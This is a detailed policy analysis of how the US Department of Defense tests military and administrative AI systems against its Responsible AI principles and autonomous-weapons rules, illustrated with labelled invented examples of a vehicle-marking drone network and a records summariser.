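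The manual's glossary also changes the meaning of two of the principles. It defines equitable AI capabilities as ones that "are fair and operate in an unbiased manner", whereas the principle that Secretary Esper adopted in 2020 requires DoD to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. A tester who followed the glossary could fail the marker for a large gap in error rates even if its developers had worked hard to close the gap.

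The glossary entry for "governable" clears up an ambiguity in the 2020 text by specifying that the AI capability itself should be able to detect unintended consequences. Testers would have to examine the software as well as the headquarters that monitors it. But a glossary in a testing manual probably can't amend a principle the Secretary adopted, so a programme at risk of failing its tests could cite the older wording.

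Other parts of the manual are less strict. Tests of the model alone "may include" tracking its bias, while tests of the model inside the complete system "must include" its interaction with other components and with people. An agency might take the first phrase as permission to skip a bias test on the model, but it would then have difficulty explaining how it had evaluated the "equitable" principle.

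### What the test plan must contain

Before operational testing, the programme's test and evaluation master plan, or an equivalent strategy, must "document and demonstrate alignment" with the five principles in the context of the mission. The Department of Defense also requires it to include:

- data cards, which describe where each dataset came from and how people collected, labelled and used it;
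- model cards, which give a model's intended uses, its limits and its results in various conditions;
- a strategy for evaluating how people and the AI work together;
- metrics for the model, such as accuracy, precision and recall;
- a list of the metrics that testers will have to measure again after fielding, as sensors, data and threats change;
- a monitoring plan.

The cards are an easy way to prevent misuse. If the card for the vehicle marker shows that developers trained the system on daytime desert footage, an officer whose unit flies at night over forest has a good reason to object to using it.

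The standard metrics are less informative about ethics. Suppose some footage contains 100 vehicles and the network draws 120 boxes, 90 of them around real vehicles. It has found 90 per cent of the vehicles (its recall), and 75 per cent of its boxes are right (its precision). Neither figure depends on where the 30 false boxes fell, though it matters a good deal whether they were scattered over empty desert or clustered on the farms of one district. DoD does tell programmes to derive further metrics for their own missions, so a programme could add a count of false boxes by district.

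The word "demonstrate" is puzzling because teams write the plan before the tests. A team can explain in the plan how it will check that crews can switch the marker off, but it can't demonstrate that they can until crews have tried. The requirement probably means that the team first shows alignment on paper, through its measures, cards and design records, and then updates the plan as results arrive. On a less careful reading, a page of assurances would be enough.

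The monitoring plan must identify changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing, and the programme manager must set the criteria that trigger that testing. Test organisations must support monitoring of fielded systems, for example through automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version, and must make it possible to detect data drift promptly.

### What the manual leaves open

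The manual has no pass mark for any of the five principles. In both places where a tester would look for specifics, DoD refers them to the Responsible AI Toolkit, in which CDAO leaves thresholds to the project team. Required performance levels come from the requirements process, so a principle gets a pass mark only if someone writes one into the requirements. That process is new, since DoD replaced its joint requirements policy in January 2026, according to DAU.

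Test agencies must define criteria for adequacy, but these apply to the test, not to the system. DoD's example criteria measure how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they resemble the real environment. The marker could therefore score very badly on an adequate test, and the manual would not establish whether that score was acceptable.

The manual does not apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning or "other advanced types of AI", and DoD intends to update it when procedures for testing them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the vehicle marker does. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to make a series of choices to reach a goal. A drone might learn to dodge interceptors this way, and nobody could label each turn as right or wrong in advance. The 2025 guidebook likewise leaves the problems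 of testing generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later releases.

The imaginary records summariser is generative AI, so its testers can't rely on the manual. The five principles still apply to it, because Hicks extended them to all of DoD's AI, and CDAO has a toolkit for generative AI. But neither the principles nor the toolkit requires anyone to keep a secret dataset of medical files or write a monitoring plan. Oddly, the manual does tell testers to plan for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

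### The January 2026 strategy

The exclusion of generative AI has mattered more since 9 January 2026, when Secretary Hegseth set out a new AI strategy in a memorandum (Department of War 2026). One of its seven lead projects, GenAI.mil, is meant to give all three million of DoD's civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models. Two others develop AI agents, one for uses ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth wants vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Most of these models are generative, so the 30-day target applies mainly to AI for which the manual has no procedures.

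Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth tells DoD to eliminate blockers. The list that follows includes "test and evaluation and certification", data sharing, contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it can run on DoD networks). This could mean that testing is a blocker, or that DoD should remove whatever is blocking testing. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the first reading.

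Defense One (2026) also counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers, but neither is in Hegseth's list. In a separate passage on Responsible AI, he rejects models with ideological "tuning", orders CDAO to set benchmarks for objectivity, and requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a company's AI.

Hegseth directed the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The manual and the five principles are department policy, so the board could probably waive either for a given programme. It could not waive the sections of Title 10 that the manual cites as authority for operational testing. Under the manual's own procedure, DOT&E approves exceptions for programmes on its oversight list. Hegseth does not explain what happens if DOT&E refuses an exception and the board grants a waiver.

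According to GAO, CDAO has reported to the same Under Secretary since August 2025, and that official's organisation also produced the developmental testing guidebook. One person therefore oversees the guidance on Responsible AI, the advice on developmental testing and the board that can set requirements aside. DOT&E is outside this reporting chain, so its independence now matters more.

Hegseth also ordered new metrics for how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects the mission. None expressly measures errors or harm to civilians, though CDAO could define mission impact broadly enough to include both.

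### Is delay riskier than imperfect alignment?

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't estimate either risk or define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system does what its makers or users intend.

The argument for fielding AI early has some merit. A unit that waits six months for a vehicle marker flies without one in the meantime, and unaided operators also mistake farm trucks for military ones. Hegseth wants to give operators AI early, collect their feedback within days and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Developers would learn things this way that they could not learn on a test range.

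A rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Testing before fielding is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *tb*. Here *p* is the chance that testing reveals a serious fault, *L* is the harm the fault would otherwise do before users found it, *t* is the months testing takes, and *b* is the benefit lost in each month of waiting.

Suppose the records summariser would save 100 staff hours a month, testing would take three months, and there is a one in ten chance that testing would reveal a fault that wastes 500 hours. Testing first would lose 300 hours and save 50 on average, so DoD should field the tool now. But if the fault is that summaries leave out drug allergies, staff hours don't measure the harm, and a three-month delay may be well worth it. Hegseth's rule requires the same decision in both cases, which seems unlikely to be right for all of DoD's uses of AI.

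The size of *L* also depends on how quickly users notice a fault. Drone crews would soon complain about boxes that lagged behind moving trucks. But they might never learn that a truck they reported as military belonged to a farmer, so their quick feedback would do little to correct that error.

Advocates of Responsible AI reply that testing speeds up adoption. DoD took this position in its 2022 plan, arguing that Responsible AI builds trust and so overcomes hesitancy. GAO similarly says that DoD should accelerate responsibly so that troops can "quickly and confidently adopt" AI. This is plausible, since crews who have been embarrassed by false boxes may switch the marker off, and a good test report might persuade them to switch it on again. DoD could check this by comparing the use of well-tested and barely tested systems, and Hegseth's usage metrics would supply some of the data.

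But adoption can rise for other reasons. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports a surge in use of the Maven Smart System, DoD's main AI platform for command and control. She attributes the surge largely to a directive from DoD's leaders to make the platform a formal programme. Even if testing does build trust, crews may trust a marker because it is good at finding tanks, however it handles farm trucks, so the reply supports tests of effectiveness better than tests of all five principles. The guidebook's case for early testing avoids this problem because testers who check for adherence to Responsible AI policies during development can spare a programme costly rework later.

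The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires agencies to adopt AI faster and also to apply "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until about October, to submit standard test methods for review. The methods may not all become public. The Secretary also had 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons.

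The president's criteria only partly overlap with the five principles. They require AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and commanders remain accountable for its lawful use. "Controllable", which means that people can monitor and correct a system, is close to "governable". Nothing in the memorandum corresponds closely to "traceable". Its rule on bias forbids the national security agencies to use AI to embed "ideological bias", which is different from a tool making more errors on reservists' files than on full-time soldiers'.

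### Which rules were in force in late 2026?

Both the manual and the 2020 principles appear to remain in force. The Department of War's list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included Manual 5000.101 in July 2026 and showed no changes to it since December 2024. Hegseth did not mention or rescind the principles in his January strategy, and in October GAO still described Responsible AI as the way DoD puts them into practice.

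This may not last. Hegseth told CDAO to make all existing AI guidance agree with his memorandum, and the president ordered DoD to bring its policies into line with NSPM-11 and review them every year. CDAO officials told GAO that their policy branch plans to write new AI policies or adjust old ones to follow guidance from the executive branch. A list of manuals also shows only changes to the text, so it would not show if the Barrier Removal Board excused a programme from the manual.

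In September 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, and DoD renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent points out that the new term does not change existing rules on AI, and the head of the office announced that its programmes would continue uninterrupted.

Under the responsible principle, DoD's people answer for the AI they develop and use. The move has made this harder for outsiders to check, because they can't find out who some of those people are. The office's new website names only two of its leaders, and in November DoD's spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System.

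### What Congress requires

Congress has passed at least one requirement that the Barrier Removal Board can't waive. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, creates a team to assess AI models across DoD. The head of CDAO leads the team, according to AGORA's database entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. DoD must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress, and the team ends by 2030.

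The team must also write an assessment framework for the whole department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The framework must cover testing procedures, security requirements and "compliance with ethical principles", according to Lawfare. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* also lists performance standards, and gives deadlines of June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for the framework.

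The framework could fill the largest gap in the manual. Its performance standards might include the thresholds that DoD has so far left to each programme, and it could extend to generative AI. Congress has also given the ethical part of testing a basis in law, where previously it depended on memoranda and manuals. However, the same office has to write the framework and carry out Hegseth's instructions on speed. It could comply by producing a checklist that requires no more than the least demanding reading of "demonstrate alignment".

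Congress is considering further legislation, some of it in the opposite direction. For the fiscal 2027 act, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate's version had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Vincent (2026) reported that month, in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, that a separate Senate bill would have DoD create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

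## How would a weapon or targeting system be tested?

A full test campaign for the vehicle marker would start with stored footage, move on to a real aircraft and finish with ordinary drone crews. Each stage costs more than the last, so testers try to find as many faults as they can while the network is still running on a server.

DoD's manual tells testers to keep some footage secret from the developers, but how they divide the footage also matters. Consecutive frames of drone video are almost identical. If developers train the network on one frame and testers use the next, the network can pass the test by memorizing a particular truck on a particular road. Testers should therefore withhold whole flights, and preferably all footage from some districts.

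### How 95 per cent accuracy can hide false alarms

Suppose the marker labels each vehicle as military or civilian and gets 95 per cent of each kind right. Testers measure this on 5,000 vehicles of each kind, because a balanced set gives them plenty of examples of both. Crews then fly the marker over a province where only one vehicle in 100 is military. A confusion matrix, which counts right and wrong answers separately for each kind of object, shows the results. All the numbers are invented.

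| | Labelled military | Labelled civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Test set: 5,000 military vehicles | 4,750 | 250 |
| Test set: 5,000 civilian vehicles | 250 | 4,750 |
| Province: 100 military vehicles | 95 | 5 |
| Province: 9,900 civilian vehicles | 495 | 9,405 |

The network is 95 per cent accurate in both the test set and the province. In the test set, 95 per cent of its military labels are correct, but in the province only 95 of 590 are, or 16 per cent. This is because far more of the vehicles in the province are civilian, so the same 5 per cent error rate produces many more false alarms. A useless system that labelled every vehicle civilian would be 99 per cent accurate there.

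The base rate here is the share of all vehicles that are military, and the formula for the records summariser's flags applies to it too. If one vehicle in 100 is military, nine in ten military labels will be correct only if the marker mislabels no more than about one civilian vehicle in 940, instead of one in 20.

Showing that a marker is that good takes a lot of footage. If testers see no errors in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need about 2,800 different civilian vehicles with no errors. 2,800 frames of the same truck would count as roughly one vehicle, because the frames are not independent.

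Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence score at which the marker applies a military label, but the marker will then miss more tanks. Testers should report both kinds of error at several settings, so that commanders can see the trade-off before someone else chooses the setting.

A targeting system's measured accuracy may not hold when the system is used on a different population. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that Israeli intelligence staff had checked several hundred people whom a system called Lavender had marked as suspected militants. They found about 90 per cent of the marks correct, and the army then allowed wide use of the system. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. Because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked, their figure accounts for the base rate of militants, but only in the population they sampled.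 If the army later ran the system on a population with a smaller proportion of militants, a larger share of the marks would be wrong.

### Unfamiliar ground and determined enemies

A system that does well on familiar footage can do badly on new footage. In 2021 Patrick Tucker of Defense One reported on an experimental Air Force network for recognising missiles. It did well on images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. On images from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost overhead, it was right about a quarter of the time but reported about 90 per cent confidence. For a drone crew, the false confidence might be worse than the errors. Testers should check whether about 90 per cent of the boxes that the marker scores at 0.9 are correct, and repeat the check in each new place.

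Weather also affects accuracy. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in 2024 that members of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven, and that Maven's figure could drop below 30 per cent in snow. Newer networks would probably do better. Neither report gives figures for false alarms, so nobody outside DoD could build a confusion matrix from them.

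Testers can't try every combination of conditions. Four kinds of terrain, four of weather, three times of day and three altitudes make 144 combinations. However, 16 carefully chosen flights can include every pair of conditions. Those flights should reveal a fault that appears whenever there is snow in a forest, but they could miss one that appears only at dusk in a snowy forest.

Testers can plan for weather more easily than for an enemy who learns. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA team that spent six days training a robot's detection software on Marines walking around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

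To test the marker, evaluators could give a unit inflatable tanks, netting and paint, show the unit what the marker detected, and let it try again to deceive the marker. If the marker finds 90 per cent of the unit's vehicles on the first day and 40 per cent on the third, the later figure is the better guide to how the marker would perform in a long war.

The unit should also try to cause false alarms, for example by fixing a pipe to a bus to look like a gun barrel. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Secretary Hegseth that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into harming allies or civilians, so that host countries would restrict American bases and overflights (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

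### Fitting the marker to the aircraft

A network that works on a server may fail on a drone for reasons that have little to do with recognising vehicles. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 metres in two seconds, so a box marking its position two seconds late may land on the car behind. If the aircraft's estimate of its camera angle is off by half a degree, a vehicle five kilometres away can appear on the map about 44 metres from its true position.

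The radio link may also compress the video, so that a network running on the ground receives blurrier images than those it was trained on. If the network runs on board, its processor may slow down in the heat. Test flights should log the original video, the video the network received and the boxes shown on the crew's screen, all timestamped by the same clock. Otherwise, engineers may retrain the network when the radio link is at fault.

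### Do crews catch the marker's mistakes?

For the responsible principle, the most direct evidence is what crews do when the marker is wrong. People often rely too much on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that watched the gauges and was usually right. These students missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without the computer missed 3 per cent. They also followed its wrong advice about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

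Students in a laboratory have less training than drone crews and less to lose, but professionals make similar errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force found in 2005 that the units' procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

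A half-day course in AI could be worse for a crew than no training. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This was an online survey with hypothetical stakes, but it suggests that testers should use crews with the same training that units will get.

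A trial of the marker might use 24 ordinary crews. Each would fly comparable missions with the marker on and off, in random order, and have 10 seconds to decide on some vehicles and 30 on others. Testers would have the marker falsely label randomly chosen trucks as military. If they used only the marker's natural errors, they couldn't tell whether a crew had relied too much on the marker or the truck would have looked military to anyone.

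The planted errors have to be about as rare as real ones, because crews who see a false box every minute will start to distrust every box. People also miss more real targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory baggage-screening task (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), they missed 7 per cent of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in 100 did. Realistic trials are therefore long. With one false label for every 20 trucks, a crew must look at 200 trucks to see ten false labels.

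Here are some invented results, scaled up to the 10,000 vehicles in the province.

| What the marker did | Vehicles | Reported as military, marker off | Reported as military, marker on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a military vehicle correctly | 95 | 76 | 90 |
| Missed a military vehicle | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Labelled a civilian vehicle correctly | 9,405 | 94 | 47 |
| Labelled a civilian vehicle as military | 495 | 5 | 50 |

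With the marker on, crews find 93 military vehicles instead of 80 and wrongly report 97 civilian ones instead of 99. An evaluator who looked only at these totals would probably call the marker effective and would miss that a truck with a false label is now ten times as likely to be reported. If the false labels fall mostly on one district, its residents bear the extra risk, while people elsewhere are safer than before.

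These crews rejected nine in ten false labels, far better than Skitka's students did. If the crews had followed 65 per cent of the false labels, they would have reported 322 of the 495 trucks.

Varying the time limit helps to show why crews accept false labels. If they accept 3 per cent of them when they have 30 seconds and 25 per cent when they have ten, the remedy is a slower procedure. If they accept the same share either way, they may have no means of checking, perhaps because the video is too coarse to distinguish a farm truck from an army truck, and their approval would be only a formality. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal, has a similar worry about the rules for autonomous weapons and wants human oversight to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

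### Testing without an operator

If the drone flew itself and chose its own targets, there would be no crew to catch mistakes. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) notes that responsibility for safety then shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It also warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test.

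The guidebook's methods include testing the software on a substitute aircraft before it controls the real one, attacking it as an enemy would, and certifying it task by task. An autonomous drone might get approval to follow a road before it got approval to search a town, much as pilots qualify for one kind of flying at a time. Testers should record what the software perceived and decided as well as what the aircraft did. Otherwise they could not tell whether a drone did not attack a bus because it recognised the bus or because it never saw it.

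The guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it does not cover the vehicle marker while the marker only draws boxes for a crew. Testers have to use DoD's separate guidebook on AI-enabled systems for that. A box on a screen can still lead to an air strike, although the distinction makes sense from an engineering perspective because the box cannot physically collide with anything.

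The Washington think tank CNAS proposed further changes in *Safe and Effective* (2025). DoD's safety rules for tests were developed for crewed aircraft, and CNAS wants DoD to adapt them to uncrewed systems, whose failure may be expensive but puts fewer lives at risk. Testers could then fly a cheap drone into smoke or icing until it crashed, and find its limits instead of estimating them. This argument is weaker for armed drones and for any drone that flies near people on the ground.

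CNAS also wants DoD to give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, so that each programme doesn't build its own. It asks for contracts to require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers may otherwise not know about "hidden AI". It recommends putting operators alongside developers early, when design changes are still cheap.

In 2024 DARPA, a DoD agency, published some results from tests in which AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. DARPA did not disclose which aircraft won. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, and DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. That is encouraging about the software, but it provides little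 evidence about whether the switch works.

### The senior review

Some weapons need approval from senior officials as well as good test results under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ..." A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find possible targets, show them to the operator, rank them and guide a missile to the selected ones.

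| Arrangement | Status under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The marker on an unarmed drone | Outside the directive | No |
| The marker on an armed drone whose operator selects every target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An armed drone that selects and attacks vehicles itself | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| A supervised gun that defends a staffed base against a sudden drone attack | Autonomous | No, if it targets only equipment |
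| A jammer that selects enemy radios itself and does no physical damage | Autonomous | No |

The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

The difference between the second and third rows can be small. An operator who tells a drone to attack a particular column of tanks has selected the targets, but one who tells it to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley has not, because DoD does not count a type of vehicle as a "specific target group". The same aircraft and software could be used either way. To address this, DoD requires senior review for any weapon with an autonomous mode (unless an exemption applies), and commanders need approval to modify a semi-autonomous weapon to work autonomously.

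The exemption for defensive weapons covers attacks that come too fast for people to choose each target. The exemption is reasonable, but these are also the attacks that leave operators the least time to notice an error. Patriot in its automatic mode would probably fall under it, and the crews in 2003 had only moments to question the software's output.

Exempt weapons still have to pass tests. DoD requires "realistic" developmental and operational testing for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how it acquires the weapon. The tests must account for enemies who adapt. Testers also have to look for unexpected behaviour when the parts work together and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. After a fielded weapon is updated, they have to check that its critical safety features still work.

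For the senior review, three officials must agree before development: the Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the research official's place. At the earlier stage they verify, among other things, that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force;
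- the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator;
- the design and the way units will use it account for risks to people and things that are not targets;
- there are plans for realistic tests and for following the five principles.

Before fielding, the officials check that tests have demonstrated the first of these, that a commander could control the weapon. For the five principles, they need only verify that use of the AI "will be consistent" with them, which is a prediction. The second list has no separate item for risks to non-targets, although they also need test results that reflect the consequences of attacking the wrong target. The directive therefore does not clearly require them to see a figure for false alarms.

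There is also no number for acceptable risk. In the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". In 2023, DoD told CDAO and the research office to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the five principles. Two years later, CNAS was still asking for testable measures of them, and singled out "equitability" as a principle that needed translating into performance figures.

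Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that DoD was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the process works because officials have repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons went through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

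The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the directive's waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements. According to AI Law Wiki, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires DoD to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, describing the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

### The legal review

Before DoD buys or modifies any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, lawyers must also review whether it is lawful. Many countries conduct these reviews under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. DoD's *Law of War Manual* tells reviewers to ask whether the weapon is designed to cause needless injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule bans it.

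An armed drone with the marker would probably pass. Its operator can aim it at a military target, so it is not inherently indiscriminate, even if most of its military labels are wrong. Separate rules govern how it is used. A commander must take feasible precautions and must not order a strike if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. A commander who knew that five in six labels were false and struck based on a label alone would be in serious legal trouble, but the weapon could still be lawful.

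The five principles cover more than the legal review does. A weapon can pass the review even if its developers took no steps against bias and nobody can reconstruct why it labelled a truck as military, but it would not meet the "equitable" and "traceable" principles. The legal review has a firmer basis, however, because officials cannot repeal the law of war with a memorandum.

Lawyers reviewing a weapon depend on testers for facts about how it performs. Without error rates for the places and conditions in which a unit will use the weapon, they have to rely on the developer's description. If an update changes those rates, their legal opinion may no longer apply.

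### The argument over "autonomous"

In NSPM-11, a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president gave DoD until early September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would reduce the dangers if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. DoD had apparently not published a new version by late 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

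Much of the argument since then has been about how to define an autonomous weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, argue that officials still think of one as a drone or a missile, while the important decisions are moving into software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones. They want the definition to cover any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

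This would close a gap. DoD might review each drone as semi-autonomous because it attacks only targets it receives from elsewhere. If those targets came from other software, no person would have selected them. The present wording arguably covers this combination already, since DoD requires an operator, defined as a person, to select the targets. But a programme office that buys only the software might not think of it as a weapon.

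Bondar and Mande are less clear about how far the new definition should reach. They say it would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". The vehicle marker fits that description because its boxes can lead to a kill, but it falls outside the definition itself because it can't engage anything. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

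CNAS had already suggested in 2025 that DoD avoid this problem by listing the characteristics that make a system hard to test and maintain, instead of relying on a comprehensive definition of AI or autonomy. Programmes with those characteristics would get extra resources and oversight. This looks like the better approach for testers, because the marker's false alarms come from how it learns and from the rarity of tanks, and are equally common whether or not the aircraft carries a missile.

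### Bills to put the rules into law

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Because of the "or", an armed drone that only identified vehicles would count as autonomous, even if its operator made every decision to fire. The bill also lists identifying targets and showing them to operators among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, so the same drone would fit both definitions.

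The overlap might not matter much in practice, because the bill would, with some exceptions, require senior approval for weapons of either kind that use AI to recommend, prioritise or engage targets. An armed drone with the marker doesn't need senior review today but probably would under the bill. The marker on an unarmed drone might still not need it, because both definitions begin with "a weapon system".

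Several of the bill's requirements would be easy to turn into tests. The bill would forbid a drone that lost its radio link from selecting and attacking new targets on its own, and testers could check this by jamming the link. Each system would have to keep records of its targeting data, its logic and its operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. The weapon's AI would also have to be consistent with the five principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so a Secretary could not weaken this legal duty by weakening the principles.

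A more modest version has advanced further in Congress. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 would write the directive's review process into law. The draft would require that people be able to supervise, interrupt and manually control a weapon, and that records be kept of how it selected targets. These requirements match "governable" and "traceable" fairly closely, but none of them would show whether a weapon made more errors in one district than in another.

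The committee would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers could use it to plant the kinds of fault that units encounter. DOT&E would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A committee staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that a new command for drones and other robotic systems would receive "some test and evaluation authorities". If the command tested the same weapons it was trying to field quickly, it would lack the independence that DoD expects of its operational test agencies.

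The House committee's version mostly leaves the matter to DoD, which would have to update the directive and consider many of the same issues but meet fewer specific requirements. Unless Congress writes the rules into law, DoD can change the senior review, its exemptions and its testing rules by issuing a new directive.

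## How would an office, medical or personnel system be tested?

The imaginary records summariser, which reduces a service member's files to one page, needs no senior review because it isn't a weapon. DoD's manual on operational testing doesn't cover it either, because the manual excludes generative AI. A bad summary harms the soldier, job applicant or patient whose file went into it, whereas the vehicle marker's false boxes on drone video endanger strangers. The person harmed by a summary may not know that software was involved, and so may never complain.

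The harm can happen in several ways. The tool might include a minor reprimand more often when the soldier is a woman (bias), or add a diagnosis that nobody made (an invented fact). It might reveal a therapy session to a promotion board that should not know about it. Or an officer might lose a deployment because of the summary, and nobody could explain which entry counted against her.

A single accuracy score can't measure any of this. Testers can mark a box drawn around a vehicle as right or wrong, but they can't mark a whole medical summary that way, because two good doctors would summarize the same file differently. Testers therefore have to divide the output into pieces that can be right or wrong. All the numbers in the worked test below are invented.

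### Paired records

To look for bias, testers could take 500 files that each contain one minor counselling entry, which a fair-minded writer might include or leave out. They would then make two copies of each file, identical except for the soldier's name, pronouns and recorded sex, and run both through the tool.

| Where the counselling entry appeared | Pairs |
|---|---|
| In both summaries | 300 |
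| In neither | 140 |
| Only in the woman's | 45 |
| Only in the man's | 15 |

The entry appears in 69 per cent of the women's summaries and 63 per cent of the men's. The evidence of bias comes from the 60 pairs in which only one summary includes the entry, the woman's in 45 and the man's in 15. If sex made no difference, either summary would be equally likely to include it, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 7,000 tests.

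A difference in 60 pairs does not by itself prove bias, because language models usually generate text partly at random and can produce two different summaries of the same file. Testers should also run pairs of identical files. If the summaries differ in 55 of 500 identical pairs, chance explains most of the 60, and the bias shows only in how unevenly those 60 pairs split.

Suppose the test plan allows a gap of two percentage points. The measured gap is six, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about three to nine, so the tool fails. Showing that a tool passes would take more data. With the same random variation, testers would need about 1,150 pairs to rule out a two-point gap, even if they measured no gap.

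Race is harder to vary because a file may suggest it through a name, home town or university as well as a recorded category. Deleting the category leaves the other clues in place, so testers should change the clues separately and together. Some differences in the system's output are correct, and testers should list the entries that justify them before they start. For example, a doctor would want to know that a woman takes a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy.

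Paired records can't reveal every kind of bias, because the two files differ only in the trait being tested. In real files, supervisors may describe the same conduct as "assertive" in a man and "abrasive" in a woman, and the summariser may repeat only the adjective. Testers should therefore also compare error rates between groups on real files, although they will have to choose between conflicting measures of fairness.

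### Omitted and invented facts

To measure accuracy, testers could use another 200 files. Before anyone runs the tool, doctors and personnel officers agree on ten facts in each file that any summary must include, such as current diagnoses and limits on duty. Two graders then separately check whether the summaries include those 2,000 facts and whether the files support each of the 4,000 statements in the summaries.

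Suppose that both graders accept 3,880 statements and both reject 40. One grader alone rejects another 50, and the other alone rejects 30. They agree on 98 per cent of the statements, but most statements were easy to judge. They agree on only a third of the 120 statements that at least one of them rejected.

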